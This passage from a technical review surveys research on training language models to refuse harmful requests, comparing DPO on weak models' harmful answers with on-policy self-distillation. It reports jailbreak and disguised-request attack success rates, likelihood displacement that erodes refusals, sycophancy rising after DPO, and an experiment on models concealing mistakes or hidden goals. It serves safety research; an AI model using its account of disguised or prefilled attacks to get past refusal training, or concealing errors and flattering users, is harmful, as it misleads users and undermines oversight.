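The gains on general benchmarks didn't extend to safety. Geng and colleagues tested the Tülu models on three benchmarks of plainly harmful requests and three jailbreak benchmarks. The table shows the average scores, where higher is safer, and the jailbreak scores of the models that wrote the pairs.

| Preference data | Refusal of harmful requests | Resistance to jailbreaks | Chosen author's resistance | Rejected author's resistance |
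|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 96.2 | 90.1 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | Many models | Many models |

Training on each dataset barely changed the target model's refusal of plain requests but reduced its resistance to jailbreaks. The data from the model pair that gave the best results on general benchmarks reduced resistance the most, by 15 points. Geng and colleagues conjecture that this happened because Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the data trained the target to behave more like the less safe of the two.

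That can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 3.2 1B, and the target model still lost 8 points. For the general decline, Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which may rarely have brought out a useful difference in safety. The scores show that weak pairs can make a model less safe when the pairs weren't selected for safety. They don't measure what happens when the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful.

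### How much the rejected answer matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues, roughly, that the rejected answer hardly matters. If so, it also hardly matters which model wrote it. Pan, Cai and colleagues used the same Tülu checkpoint and had a reward model rank five answers to each prompt by quality. They measured the results mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the target's answers with reference answers, with a correction for length.

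On UltraFeedback prompts, with the best answer fixed as the chosen one, changing the rejected answer from the second-best to the worst raised the score from 33.6 to 36.5. With the worst answer fixed as the rejected one, changing the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. In a more controlled comparison with identical chosen answers, widening the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

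They also sampled the rejected answers from the target itself during training, with the chosen answers fixed. This scored 37.6, close to the 35.8 from supervised training on the chosen answers alone. Pan, Cai and colleagues prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent when β is small. The reason is a standard identity, that pushing against a model's own samples has no effect on average:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; 0$$

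At the first step every pair has the same weight, so the rejected half of the gradient cancels out. As training continues, the rejected half mostly keeps the target near the reference model.

This result doesn't apply directly to refusal training, where only harmful samples serve as negatives. But the identity also helps there. With *q* for the distribution of the harmful answers' author, and the earlier split between complying (*C*) and what the model then writes, the average push from the rejected half at the first step is proportional to

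$$-\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(C\mid x)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

The first term makes the target less likely to comply, and it is the same whoever wrote the answers. The second makes the author's text less likely among the answers the target would write if it complied. When the target is the author, the second term averages to zero by the same identity. Training on another model's answers therefore discourages compliance as much as training on the target's own, but it also changes what the target would write if it complied.

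In the earlier three-response example, the useful term lowers the capable answer's logit by 0.9 and the extra term raises it by 1.0, so the weak negative doesn't help. But that example gives every response its own parameters. If a real model computes whether to comply largely separately from what to write, the two terms need not cancel, and a weak model's harmful answer could be nearly as good a negative as the target's own. How separate these computations are in a frontier model is an empirical question.

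The rejected half does help in ordinary DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* found that removing it early in training lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, as did removing the chosen half late in training. The paper's interpretation is that whichever half isn't driving the model towards its final answers restrains the one that is. A variant of DPO that gradually shifts emphasis from the chosen half to the rejected half beat the standard version on models with up to 8 billion parameters. These results concern helpfulness, and the experiments don't vary who wrote the rejected answers.

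### When borrowed pairs work better than the target's own

Whether a model trains better on other models' answers or its own depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on UltraFeedback's existing answers and, separately, on answers each model had written to the same prompts. The preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs, so the comparison avoids some of the labelling problems in *More is Less*. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

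| Target | Before DPO | Borrowed pairs | Target's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised training only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Borrowed pairs worked better than Zephyr's own in the first round but worse in the second. After one round of borrowed pairs, a second round of them added 3.0 points, while a round of Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5. For Llama 3, which had already been through full post-training, a second round of borrowed pairs added 0.1 points, compared with 12.8 from its own.

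Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. Early on, a model has not yet learned the preferences and benefits from diverse answers. Later, it benefits more from high-quality answers, which it can generate itself. So far this explanation mostly restates the results, although the paper also proposes a separate way to measure which stage a model has reached.

If the account holds for safety, weak models' harmful answers would be most useful in a model's first round of refusal training and add little after that. A frontier model late in post-training would be more like Llama 3 than Zephyr. But the experiment replaced both answers in each pair and measured helpfulness, so it can't show the effect of using another model's text only for the rejected answers.

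### Foreign mistakes in honesty training

In one experiment on a much larger model, training worked clearly better with mistakes the model would not make than with its own. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1, OpenAI's flagship model of early 2025, to admit its errors. Each training conversation has a factual question, an answer (wrong in half the conversations), a question about whether the answer was a lie, and an honest reply. In one version, the wrong answers were multiple-choice options that GPT-4.1 never picked in ten attempts. In the other, they were wrong answers it had given. The questions and format were otherwise the same.

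Chaurasia and colleagues had expected the model's own mistakes to make better training data. They tested both versions on new questions, presenting a right or wrong answer as the model's own and instructing it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. The score was the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. The version trained on foreign mistakes scored 48 points, and the version trained on its own mistakes scored 5, no better than GPT-4.1 without the training. The version trained on foreign mistakes also did better in a different test, where the model acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address, and then had to admit that goal.

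Training on the foreign mistakes made GPT-4.1 much less accurate. On factual questions it had previously answered correctly, this version was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained on GPT-4.1's own mistakes and 9% for the model without this training. Chaurasia and colleagues attribute this to the method, which trains the model to give false answers as well as to confess them. DPO wouldn't have the same problem, because it makes the bad answer less likely.

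The reason for the advantage remains unclear, and the evidence counts against two possible explanations. The first is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them doesn't teach honesty. But a version trained on mistakes that GPT-4.1 made only occasionally did about as badly as one trained on mistakes it made most of the time. The second is that the model learned to disown only its own answers, but both versions rejected wrong answers that weren't their own 89% of the time.

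This evidence is about confession rather than refusal, and it comes from one model and mostly a single random seed. The test under pressure used only 100 questions. In refusal training, the nearest equivalent is probably DOOR's use of harmful openings. If the result carried over, openings written by other models might teach a model to break off more generally than its own openings would. The study is still a reason not to assume that a model's own bad outputs are always the better examples.

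### Differences nobody intended to teach

DPO learns the ratio between two authors' probabilities for a completion, so it can also pick up differences between them that are unrelated to the purpose of the data. Blank and colleagues found this with sycophantic agreement, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then pushed back with 11 different objections. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

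The preference data contains no obvious examples of sycophancy. Only 11 of its roughly 260,000 pairs have a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give in to a wrong objection in any of them. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the delta-learning pairs, is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%.

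Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on pairs from different authors. The log ratio of the two authors' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other preference methods increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, whereas supervised training on the chosen answers increased it less than half as much. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, so the signal is spread across many pairs.

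These results qualify the claim that the rejected answer hardly matters. It may matter little for average quality once it is bad enough, but the author of the rejected answers can strongly affect other behaviour. Halving the rejected author's sycophancy changes the logarithm of the ratio as much as doubling the chosen author's.

The same mechanism could help refusal training. If all of an uncensored model's writing reflects a willingness to help with anything, the target may learn to avoid that willingness without ever seeing a capable harmful answer. But it may also learn to avoid whatever else distinguishes the uncensored model, including its incompetence. A weak, compliant model that rarely argues with the user could differ from the refusals' author in many other ways. A developer who checks individual pairs would probably not notice any of this.

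### From quality to harm

In most of these experiments, the model was meant to learn from differences in quality. In refusal training, it has to learn the difference between refusing and giving dangerous instructions, which is far more obvious than the difference between two small Qwen models' answers. The size of the difference is therefore unlikely to limit what the model learns, even if the instructions are poor.

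In theory, a weak model's harmful answers could also be enough to suppress capable ones. Suppose the weak model writes a particular dangerous answer once in a million attempts, and the source of the refusals produces it once in a billion. The ratio in the DPO formula is then 1/1,000, and with β = 0.1 the ideal model gives that answer 10³⁰ times less often than the reference model does, before rescaling. But the formula assumes unlimited data. A dataset of 10,000 harmful answers from the weak model would have only about a 1% chance of containing that answer, so in practice the target model has to generalise from the harmful answers it does see.

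Refusal is in one way easier to teach from weak completions than quality is, because a model can often decide to refuse from the prompt alone, as in Pan, Liu and colleagues' prompt-labelling experiment. The prompt is the same whichever model wrote the harmful answer, so weak completions are probably good enough for plainly dangerous requests, where the target model needs to learn little from their content.

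The content of the harmful completions should matter more when the prompt is less obviously harmful, as when an attacker disguises the purpose of a request or splits it into innocent-looking parts. The stronger model then has to recognise the danger in what it is about to write, and a weak model's vague or mistaken answer may be a poor example of that danger. A benchmark's average score can rise even as answers to a few questions get worse, which matters because someone seeking dangerous instructions needs only one prompt that works.

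## Training on the target model's own harmful completions

If a weaker model's harmful answers don't represent what the target model would write, a developer could train the target on its own harmful answers. But an aligned model writes few of them. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) gave plain harmful requests from four test sets to three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the test sets and four automatic judges, 2.15% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were harmful, compared with 4.69% of Qwen2.5 7B's and 26.76% of Mistral 7B's.

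Those few answers are also unevenly spread across the four collections. On JailbreakBench, no judge found any harmful answers from Llama. A training set built from Llama's spontaneous failures would therefore leave out whole groups of requests. The judges also disagreed about how many answers were harmful, with ratings for Mistral on JailbreakBench ranging from 21% to 49%.

Chae and colleagues report that preference training on refusals paired with elicited harmful answers made models more resistant to harmful prompts while preserving their general abilities. They left Llama and Qwen out of this test because both were already too well aligned to show much benefit.

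### When both answers are refusals

A developer who samples two answers per prompt from an aligned model will mostly get two refusals. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) showed that DPO on such data can make a model much less safe.

Razin and colleagues started from two moderately aligned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. When both answers were refusals or neither was, the preference model PairRM picked the better one. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs and kept the rest for testing.

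In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. During training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the training's only goal, so a competing goal such as helpfulness can't explain the drop. In one case, Llama gave two almost identical refusals before DPO when asked to write a recruiting email for a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email afterward.

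The sampling also produced few useful pairs, meaning pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. If 74.4% of Llama's sampled answers were refusals and more than 70% of its pairs contained two refusals, then fewer than 9% of its pairs can have been useful. For Gemma, the limit is about 21%.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, their term for the fall in the chosen answers' likelihood that often accompanies DPO. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as compliance in place of refusal.

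Training a model to prefer one response over another can make the preferred response less likely, even in very small experiments. In each training run, Razin and colleagues used a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt. Researchers had previously attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between many examples, but it can occur without any of these.

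The cause is in how a language model scores its next token. The model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. It also has a list of the same length, **W**<sub>*z*</sub>, for every token *z* in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two lists is the token's logit. A DPO step on a single-token pair moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's list and away from the rejected token's. For any other token, the result is

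$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(z\mid x) \;\propto\; \big\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\ \mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}\big\rangle + \text{a term that is the same for every } z$$

An invented example with two numbers per word shows how "Yes" can become more likely. The first number represents agreement and the second emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, −1), which is "No" minus "Never". Counting only this movement, the logit of "Never" changes by −3, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +1. The logit of "No" therefore rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both.

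Two refusals could differ in much the same way. If PairRM ranked the softer one higher, training the model away from the firmer one would also move it towards compliance. The direction of this change depends on the difference between the two answers, whereas the squeezing effect moves probability towards outputs that were already likely.

### Finding the harmful pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write *H<sub>w</sub>* for the sum of the hidden embeddings at all the tokens of the chosen answer, and *H<sub>l</sub>* for the same sum over the rejected answer. Then

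$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the target model represents the two answers more similarly, so training on them should lower the chosen answer's probability more. The score depends on the model, and computing it takes one pass over the data and no training.

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost. Two simpler measures did not predict this loss. One was the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other.

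Refusal data needs an adjustment because the score rises with the length of the rejected answer. Suppose the average hidden embedding is (2, 1) for the chosen refusal, (2, 2) for another refusal and (0, 1) for a harmful answer. If both refusals have 15 tokens and the harmful answer has 400, the raw score is 225 for the two refusals and 4,875 for the mixed pair of chosen refusal and harmful answer, so it wrongly rates the mixed pair as more similar. With averages instead of sums, the scores are 1 for the two refusals and −4 for the mixed pair. Razin and colleagues used this length-normalised version to filter the SORRY-Bench data, although their theory leads to the version with sums.

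Mixed pairs, with one refusal and one non-refusal, tended to have the lowest normalised scores. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more pairs were kept. That limit is roughly what one would expect if mixed pairs were as rare as the figures above imply. Discarding every pair with two refusals or two non-refusals might have much of the same effect.

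The table shows how the refusal rate and the log-probability of the chosen answers changed in each version of the experiment.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all of the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same, with a supervised term added to the loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Didn't fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% of its own pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |
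| DPO on other models' answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | Didn't fall |

The chosen refusals became much less likely even with the filtered data, but the models refused more often. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. The supervised term made the chosen refusals more likely but raised the refusal rate less than the filter did. A developer who tracked only the likelihood of the chosen answers would have wrongly ranked the supervised term above the filter.

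### A rare comparison with borrowed answers

The table's last row comes from one of the few refusal experiments that compare a model's own pairs with pairs from other models. SORRY-Bench includes "gold" answers written by a varied set of pretrained and safety-trained models and labelled by people. Training on pairs of these answers caused neither likelihood displacement nor a drop in refusals. The chosen answers also became more likely with IPO, a variant of DPO.

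Off-policy data did better than on-policy data here, but mainly because the on-policy data was so poor. The borrowed pairs differed from the models' own in who wrote the refusals, who wrote the harmful answers, who labelled the pairs, and how often a pair was mixed (one refusal and one harmful answer). The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. A fair test of whether it matters who wrote the harmful answers would keep the refusals fixed, swap only the harmful answers, and use only mixed pairs. The refusals may also have become more likely partly because a refusal written by another model usually starts out less probable and has more room to rise.

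The result suggests that, at this size, too little contrast within the pairs can do more damage than using answers written by another model. Pairs from the target alone gave the lowest attack success rates in *More is Less*, perhaps because a reward model had picked the best and worst answers from a set instead of comparing only two. Whether on-policy preference data helps or hurts seems to depend heavily on whether the model still produces both safe and harmful answers.

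### Sources close to the target

A developer who wants mixed pairs has to get the harmful half from a source close to the target model. The table compares the main options. Its last column is mostly inference, because no experiment seems to have measured all of these sources against the same target.

| Source | Target's current weights? | Plain prompt? | Probable difference from the target's own harmful answers |
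|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, keeping the rare harmful answers | Yes | Yes | None on a given prompt, but many prompts yield nothing |
| The target with an altered prompt | Yes | No | Wording and content that respond to the alteration |
| A checkpoint from before safety training | No | Yes | Lacks whatever later training added, including style and skill |
| A helpful-only sibling | No | Yes | Small if the rest of its post-training matches the target's |
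| A copy of the target tuned to comply | No | Yes | Takes on some of the style of the tuning data |

Repeated sampling is the only strictly on-policy option, but it biases the data because it collects answers mainly to the requests that the model is least likely to refuse. Refusal may matter least for those requests.

Altering the prompt looks on-policy because the target's own weights write the text. Training, however, attaches the answer to the plain prompt *x*, while the model wrote it in response to some other prompt *x*′. The push on the content of the negatives, which averages to zero at the first step when they are the target's own compliant answers to *x*, then becomes

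$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x',C)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

This is generally not zero unless the model would write the same things in both cases. Weighting each answer by its probability under *x* divided by its probability under *x*′ would correct for the difference in principle, but the weights become unmanageable in practice. If the log-probabilities differ by only 0.05 per token, the ratio for a 400-token answer is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

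Adding an instruction may change more than whether a model complies. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's next-token predictions with and without an instruction to refuse, at the same places in the same text. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the difference. Of those tokens, 71% were unrelated to safety, and these accounted for about half of that 80%. Many were function words or punctuation. Instructions that lead to compliance presumably have similar side effects.

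For a frontier developer, a helpful-only version of the target model is probably the most practical source, because it answers direct requests of every kind. An early checkpoint needs no extra training, but a frontier model may gain much of its problem-solving ability late in post-training, in which case the checkpoint's harmful answers would be weaker than the target's.

### An experiment where DPO changed nothing

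Manacá is a family of small Brazilian Portuguese models from LNCC, a national research laboratory. Harmful completions were easy to get from these models, because they complied with almost every harmful request before safety training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to change this with DPO, on models with 1.72 billion parameters.

The first attempt used pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, with no text from the model. The next was on-policy in the looser sense, because it paired a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had given. The last attempt, on the newer generation of the model, used other people's preference data, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers.

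Only the on-policy attempt comes with detailed figures. In its longer run (153 steps), the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful answer on nearly every training pair, but it then refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues conclude that DPO's training metrics measure a choice between two fixed texts, whereas behaviour depends on which token the model picks first when it writes freely.

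Menezes and colleagues describe the final margin of about 1.0 as perfect, but DPO's margin has no upper limit. If they report rewards in the usual way, multiplied by β (0.1 here), training made the refusals about 4,900 times more likely and the harmful answers about 6 times less likely. The model's behaviour may still have changed little. If it originally began a refusal once in a million attempts, it would now do so only about once in 200. The weight on each pair was also still about half its starting value when the run ended, so DPO could still have changed the model substantially. Longer training or a higher learning rate might have changed the result.

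These attempts can't be used to compare on-policy and off-policy negatives, because the datasets differed in size and content as well as authorship, and one attempt used a different generation of the model. The off-policy attempts also have no published refusal rates. Even zero refusals out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%.

The successful method was supervised training without any harmful completions. The final mixture had 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests and 1,700 general examples. The trained model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, up from about 1–3%, and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. An automatic check didn't count six of its answers to the harmful requests as refusals, but the developers read them and found only one real failure.

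### Correcting the model's own text

Several methods from 2026 keep the training on-policy without building pairs. The target model, called the student, answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model serves as the teacher. The teacher gets a version of the prompt that makes safe behaviour easy, and it computes next-token probabilities at every point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student begins to comply with a harmful request, training corrects it at those points, and nobody has to supply a harmful answer in advance.

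Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. On harmful prompts, the teacher gets an extra instruction *c* that encourages refusal. Leaving out the matching part for harmless prompts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

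*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues used an equal mixture of this divergence and the same divergence with teacher and student swapped.

The method fails if the instruction doesn't make the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues tried 30 instructions and picked the one that most often turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. Across three models, instructions that corrected unsafe answers more often also led to safer students, but they trained with only three instructions per model, so this pattern is based on few data points.

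The table compares OPSA with two kinds of supervised training on prompts from the same dataset. In SafeChain, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. In ThinkSafe, the target model wrote its own answers before training, with an instruction to refuse the harmful prompts. The figures are the average percentage of harmful answers on three benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
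|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 | 46.7 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 | 40.5 | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3 | 51.1 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8 | 34.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

On average, the harmful rate was 41% with answers from the larger model, 17% with the target's own fixed answers and 12% with OPSA. Most of the improvement came from using the target's own safe answers, and less from correcting its text during training. Neither kind of supervised training used harmful answers, so this is evidence about whether it matters who wrote the safe ones. Filtering may also explain part of the gap, because ThinkSafe's developers used a safety classifier to discard unsafe answers.

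OPSA did especially well against attacks that force the start of a compliant answer. On both of the larger Qwen3 models, none of these attacks succeeded after training. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attacker that keeps rewriting its request in response to the model's answers. On Qwen3 8B, for example, that attack succeeded 12.8% of the time with OPSA and 8.6% with ThinkSafe.

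### Where the corrections fall

On harmful prompts, the teacher and student differ mostly at the start of an answer. For Qwen3 0.6B, Fu and colleagues found that the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about 30. It was largest at words that open a compliant answer and at formatting such as titles.

Liu and colleagues found that the further the student gets into an unsafe answer, the less often the teacher can bring it back to safety, even with its special instruction. The teacher processes the student's text as if it were its own, and after enough unsafe text it tends to continue unsafely, so its later corrections can be useless or even harmful.

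Their method, EOPSA, measures how often the teacher rescues an answer at several lengths and stops the student at the longest length where the teacher still does so reliably. This limit rises as the student becomes safer. EOPSA also ignores differences unrelated to safety, so only about 2% of tokens contribute to training. Liu and colleagues report that this improves safety and preserves reasoning better than using every token, with about half the computation for generating answers. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, the largest tested with any of these methods.

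A capable model's harmful answer differs from a weak one's mainly in its technical detail, which comes well after the first 30 tokens. If refusal training mostly changes the target model's behavior within those tokens, much of the advantage of using the target's own answers comes from their realistic openings, which a weaker model can probably imitate fairly well. This applies less to requests that look innocent.

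### Consistency between plain and disguised requests

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, give the teacher no extra instruction. The student gets a disguised harmful request *x*′ and the teacher gets the plain version *x*, which it already refuses. For each token the student writes, the method computes

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x',y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

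Training makes tokens with a high δ less likely and tokens with a low δ more likely. For example, if the student opens with an agreeable word that has a probability of 0.5 under the student and 0.001 under the teacher, δ is about 6.2 and the word becomes less likely. If it opens with a refusing word that has a probability of 0.4 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher, δ is about −0.8 and the word becomes more likely.

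Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on only 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions. On 100 new requests with fixed disguises, training cut the attack success rates from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. Supervised training on the teacher's fixed refusals did almost as well, with rates of 0%, 4% and 0%.

They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. Attacks on the undefended models succeeded 97% of the time on average. Attacks on the supervised versions of the two Qwen models succeeded about 12% and 4% of the time, compared with 0% and 1% for the on-policy versions. Attack success differed little between the two versions of gpt-oss-20b, but supervised training reduced that model's accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability, while on-policy training preserved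 much more of it.

These results favour on-policy training over fixed refusals. They don't show how on-policy training compares with DPO, which Han and colleagues didn't test, or with training on harmful answers from other models.

### Adversarial self-distillation

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* also pairs a student under attack with a teacher that gets the original request. It adds repeated rounds, each of which starts by building a fresh set of attacks against the current model. The student answers these attacks many times during training. A judge scores each answer, and only the harmful ones count towards the main loss. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to where it started.

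The paper also gives a theoretical argument for training on the model's own text. The possible answers to a prompt form a branching tree, with a choice of token at every fork, and a fixed training answer follows a single path through it. The paper proves that two models can have the same training loss even if, after some compliant opening off that path, one always returns to refusing and the other never does. A harmful answer borrowed from another model is a fixed path that the target model would probably seldom take. The proof assumes that training at one fork has no effect on any other. Real models share parameters across all forks, so the result shows only that the loss allows this difference in behavior and doesn't predict what a trained model will do.

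To test recovery, the researchers made trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B continue from the first few tokens of 59 compliant answers. For every length of opening they tried, the self-distilled version refused or changed the subject more often than one trained by distributional adversarial training, an existing method that uses fixed refusals and penalises fixed harmful answers. The self-distilled versions of both models in the study were harder to attack, but they still refused too many legitimate requests.

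### If the model never complies

All the models in these experiments gave many harmful answers before training, at least under attack. A well-aligned frontier model may give almost none, and the methods behave differently in that case.

When DPO uses pairs sampled from the model itself, both responses in each pair are refusals. Training on such pairs reduced refusal rates in the SORRY-Bench experiment. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward gives every refusal about the same score, so it can reinforce only differences in helpfulness or wording.

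OPSA still provides a weak signal, because it compares the whole distribution at each token, not only the sampled token. Suppose the student gives a compliant opening a probability of one in 10,000 and the teacher gives it one in 100 million. In the half of the loss that weights each difference by the student's probability, that opening contributes about 0.0009, compared with about 2 for an opening with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The student could therefore become slightly less likely to start complying, but it would get no correction for what follows a compliant opening.

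Consistency training uses only the tokens the student writes. If the student always refuses, this training teaches it to word its refusals of disguised requests more like its refusals of plain ones. In adversarial self-distillation, the main loss is zero when the judge finds no harmful answers, which leaves only the loss term for harmless prompts.

On-policy methods depend on finding prompts that still elicit harmful completions from the target model, whereas DPO with borrowed negatives does not. Adversarial self-distillation looks for such prompts by using new attacks in each round, but it exposes only the failures those attacks trigger. A frontier model could therefore pass every round and still comply with a harmful request that wasn't tested.

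## How a capable model's harmful answers differ from a weak model's

Most experiments with borrowed completions vary the source of the harmful answers but don't check whether those answers would work. A frontier model's answers could be more accurate and complete than a weak model's, and it could also adapt to follow-up questions or carry out the plan itself with tools. How much this matters depends on the type of harm, because a weak model can write convincing abuse but is much less likely to give reliable expert help.

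### Scoring the quality of a harmful answer

Many attack success rates count every answer that isn't a refusal, so a useless answer counts as much as a dangerous one. StrongREJECT (2024) was an early attempt to fix this by also scoring quality. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that StrongREJECT's developers found many published jailbreaks got answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to harmless prompts.

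*Speak Easy* (2025) divides harmfulness into four attributes, including coherence and actionability (clear steps a user could follow). The researchers took 10 harmful answers that had all four attributes and used GPT-4 to turn each into 16 versions with different combinations of the attributes. People then rated every version on each attribute and on overall harm.

Ratings like these don't reliably show whether an answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that judging harmful instructions takes expertise that both human raters and judge models may lack. Weak models can also score near the top of the scale. When Lin and colleagues tested an uncensored model with 7 billion parameters, two judge models gave its answers average harm scores of 4.84 and 4.87, apparently out of 5. A frontier model could score only slightly higher, although its answers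 to technical requests would presumably be much better.

Researchers who want to measure correctness therefore mostly use harmless questions with known answers, in fields close to the dangerous ones. They have to assume that a model's accuracy on these questions carries over to harmful requests.

### Accuracy

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their refusals. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, compared with 25% for random guessing. Removing the refusals hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance with openly dangerous requests from under 5% for most of the models to as much as 95%.

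To estimate how dangerous each model was, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied its accuracy by its compliance rate. At 95% compliance, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. They warn that this overestimates the danger if models answer harmful questions less accurately than harmless ones.

A modest gap in accuracy can become large when an answer depends on many facts. On 1,000 questions from the same collection, Nikolić and colleagues measured an accuracy of 69.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of many models that write harmful training data, and 82.8% for Llama 3.1 405B. If a procedure depended on ten facts, and each model got each fact right independently at those rates, the smaller model would get all ten right about 2.6% of the time and the larger one about 15% of the time. The real figures would differ because multiple-choice scores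 include lucky guesses and a model's errors tend to cluster in the same subjects.

### Detail, persuasion and reasoning

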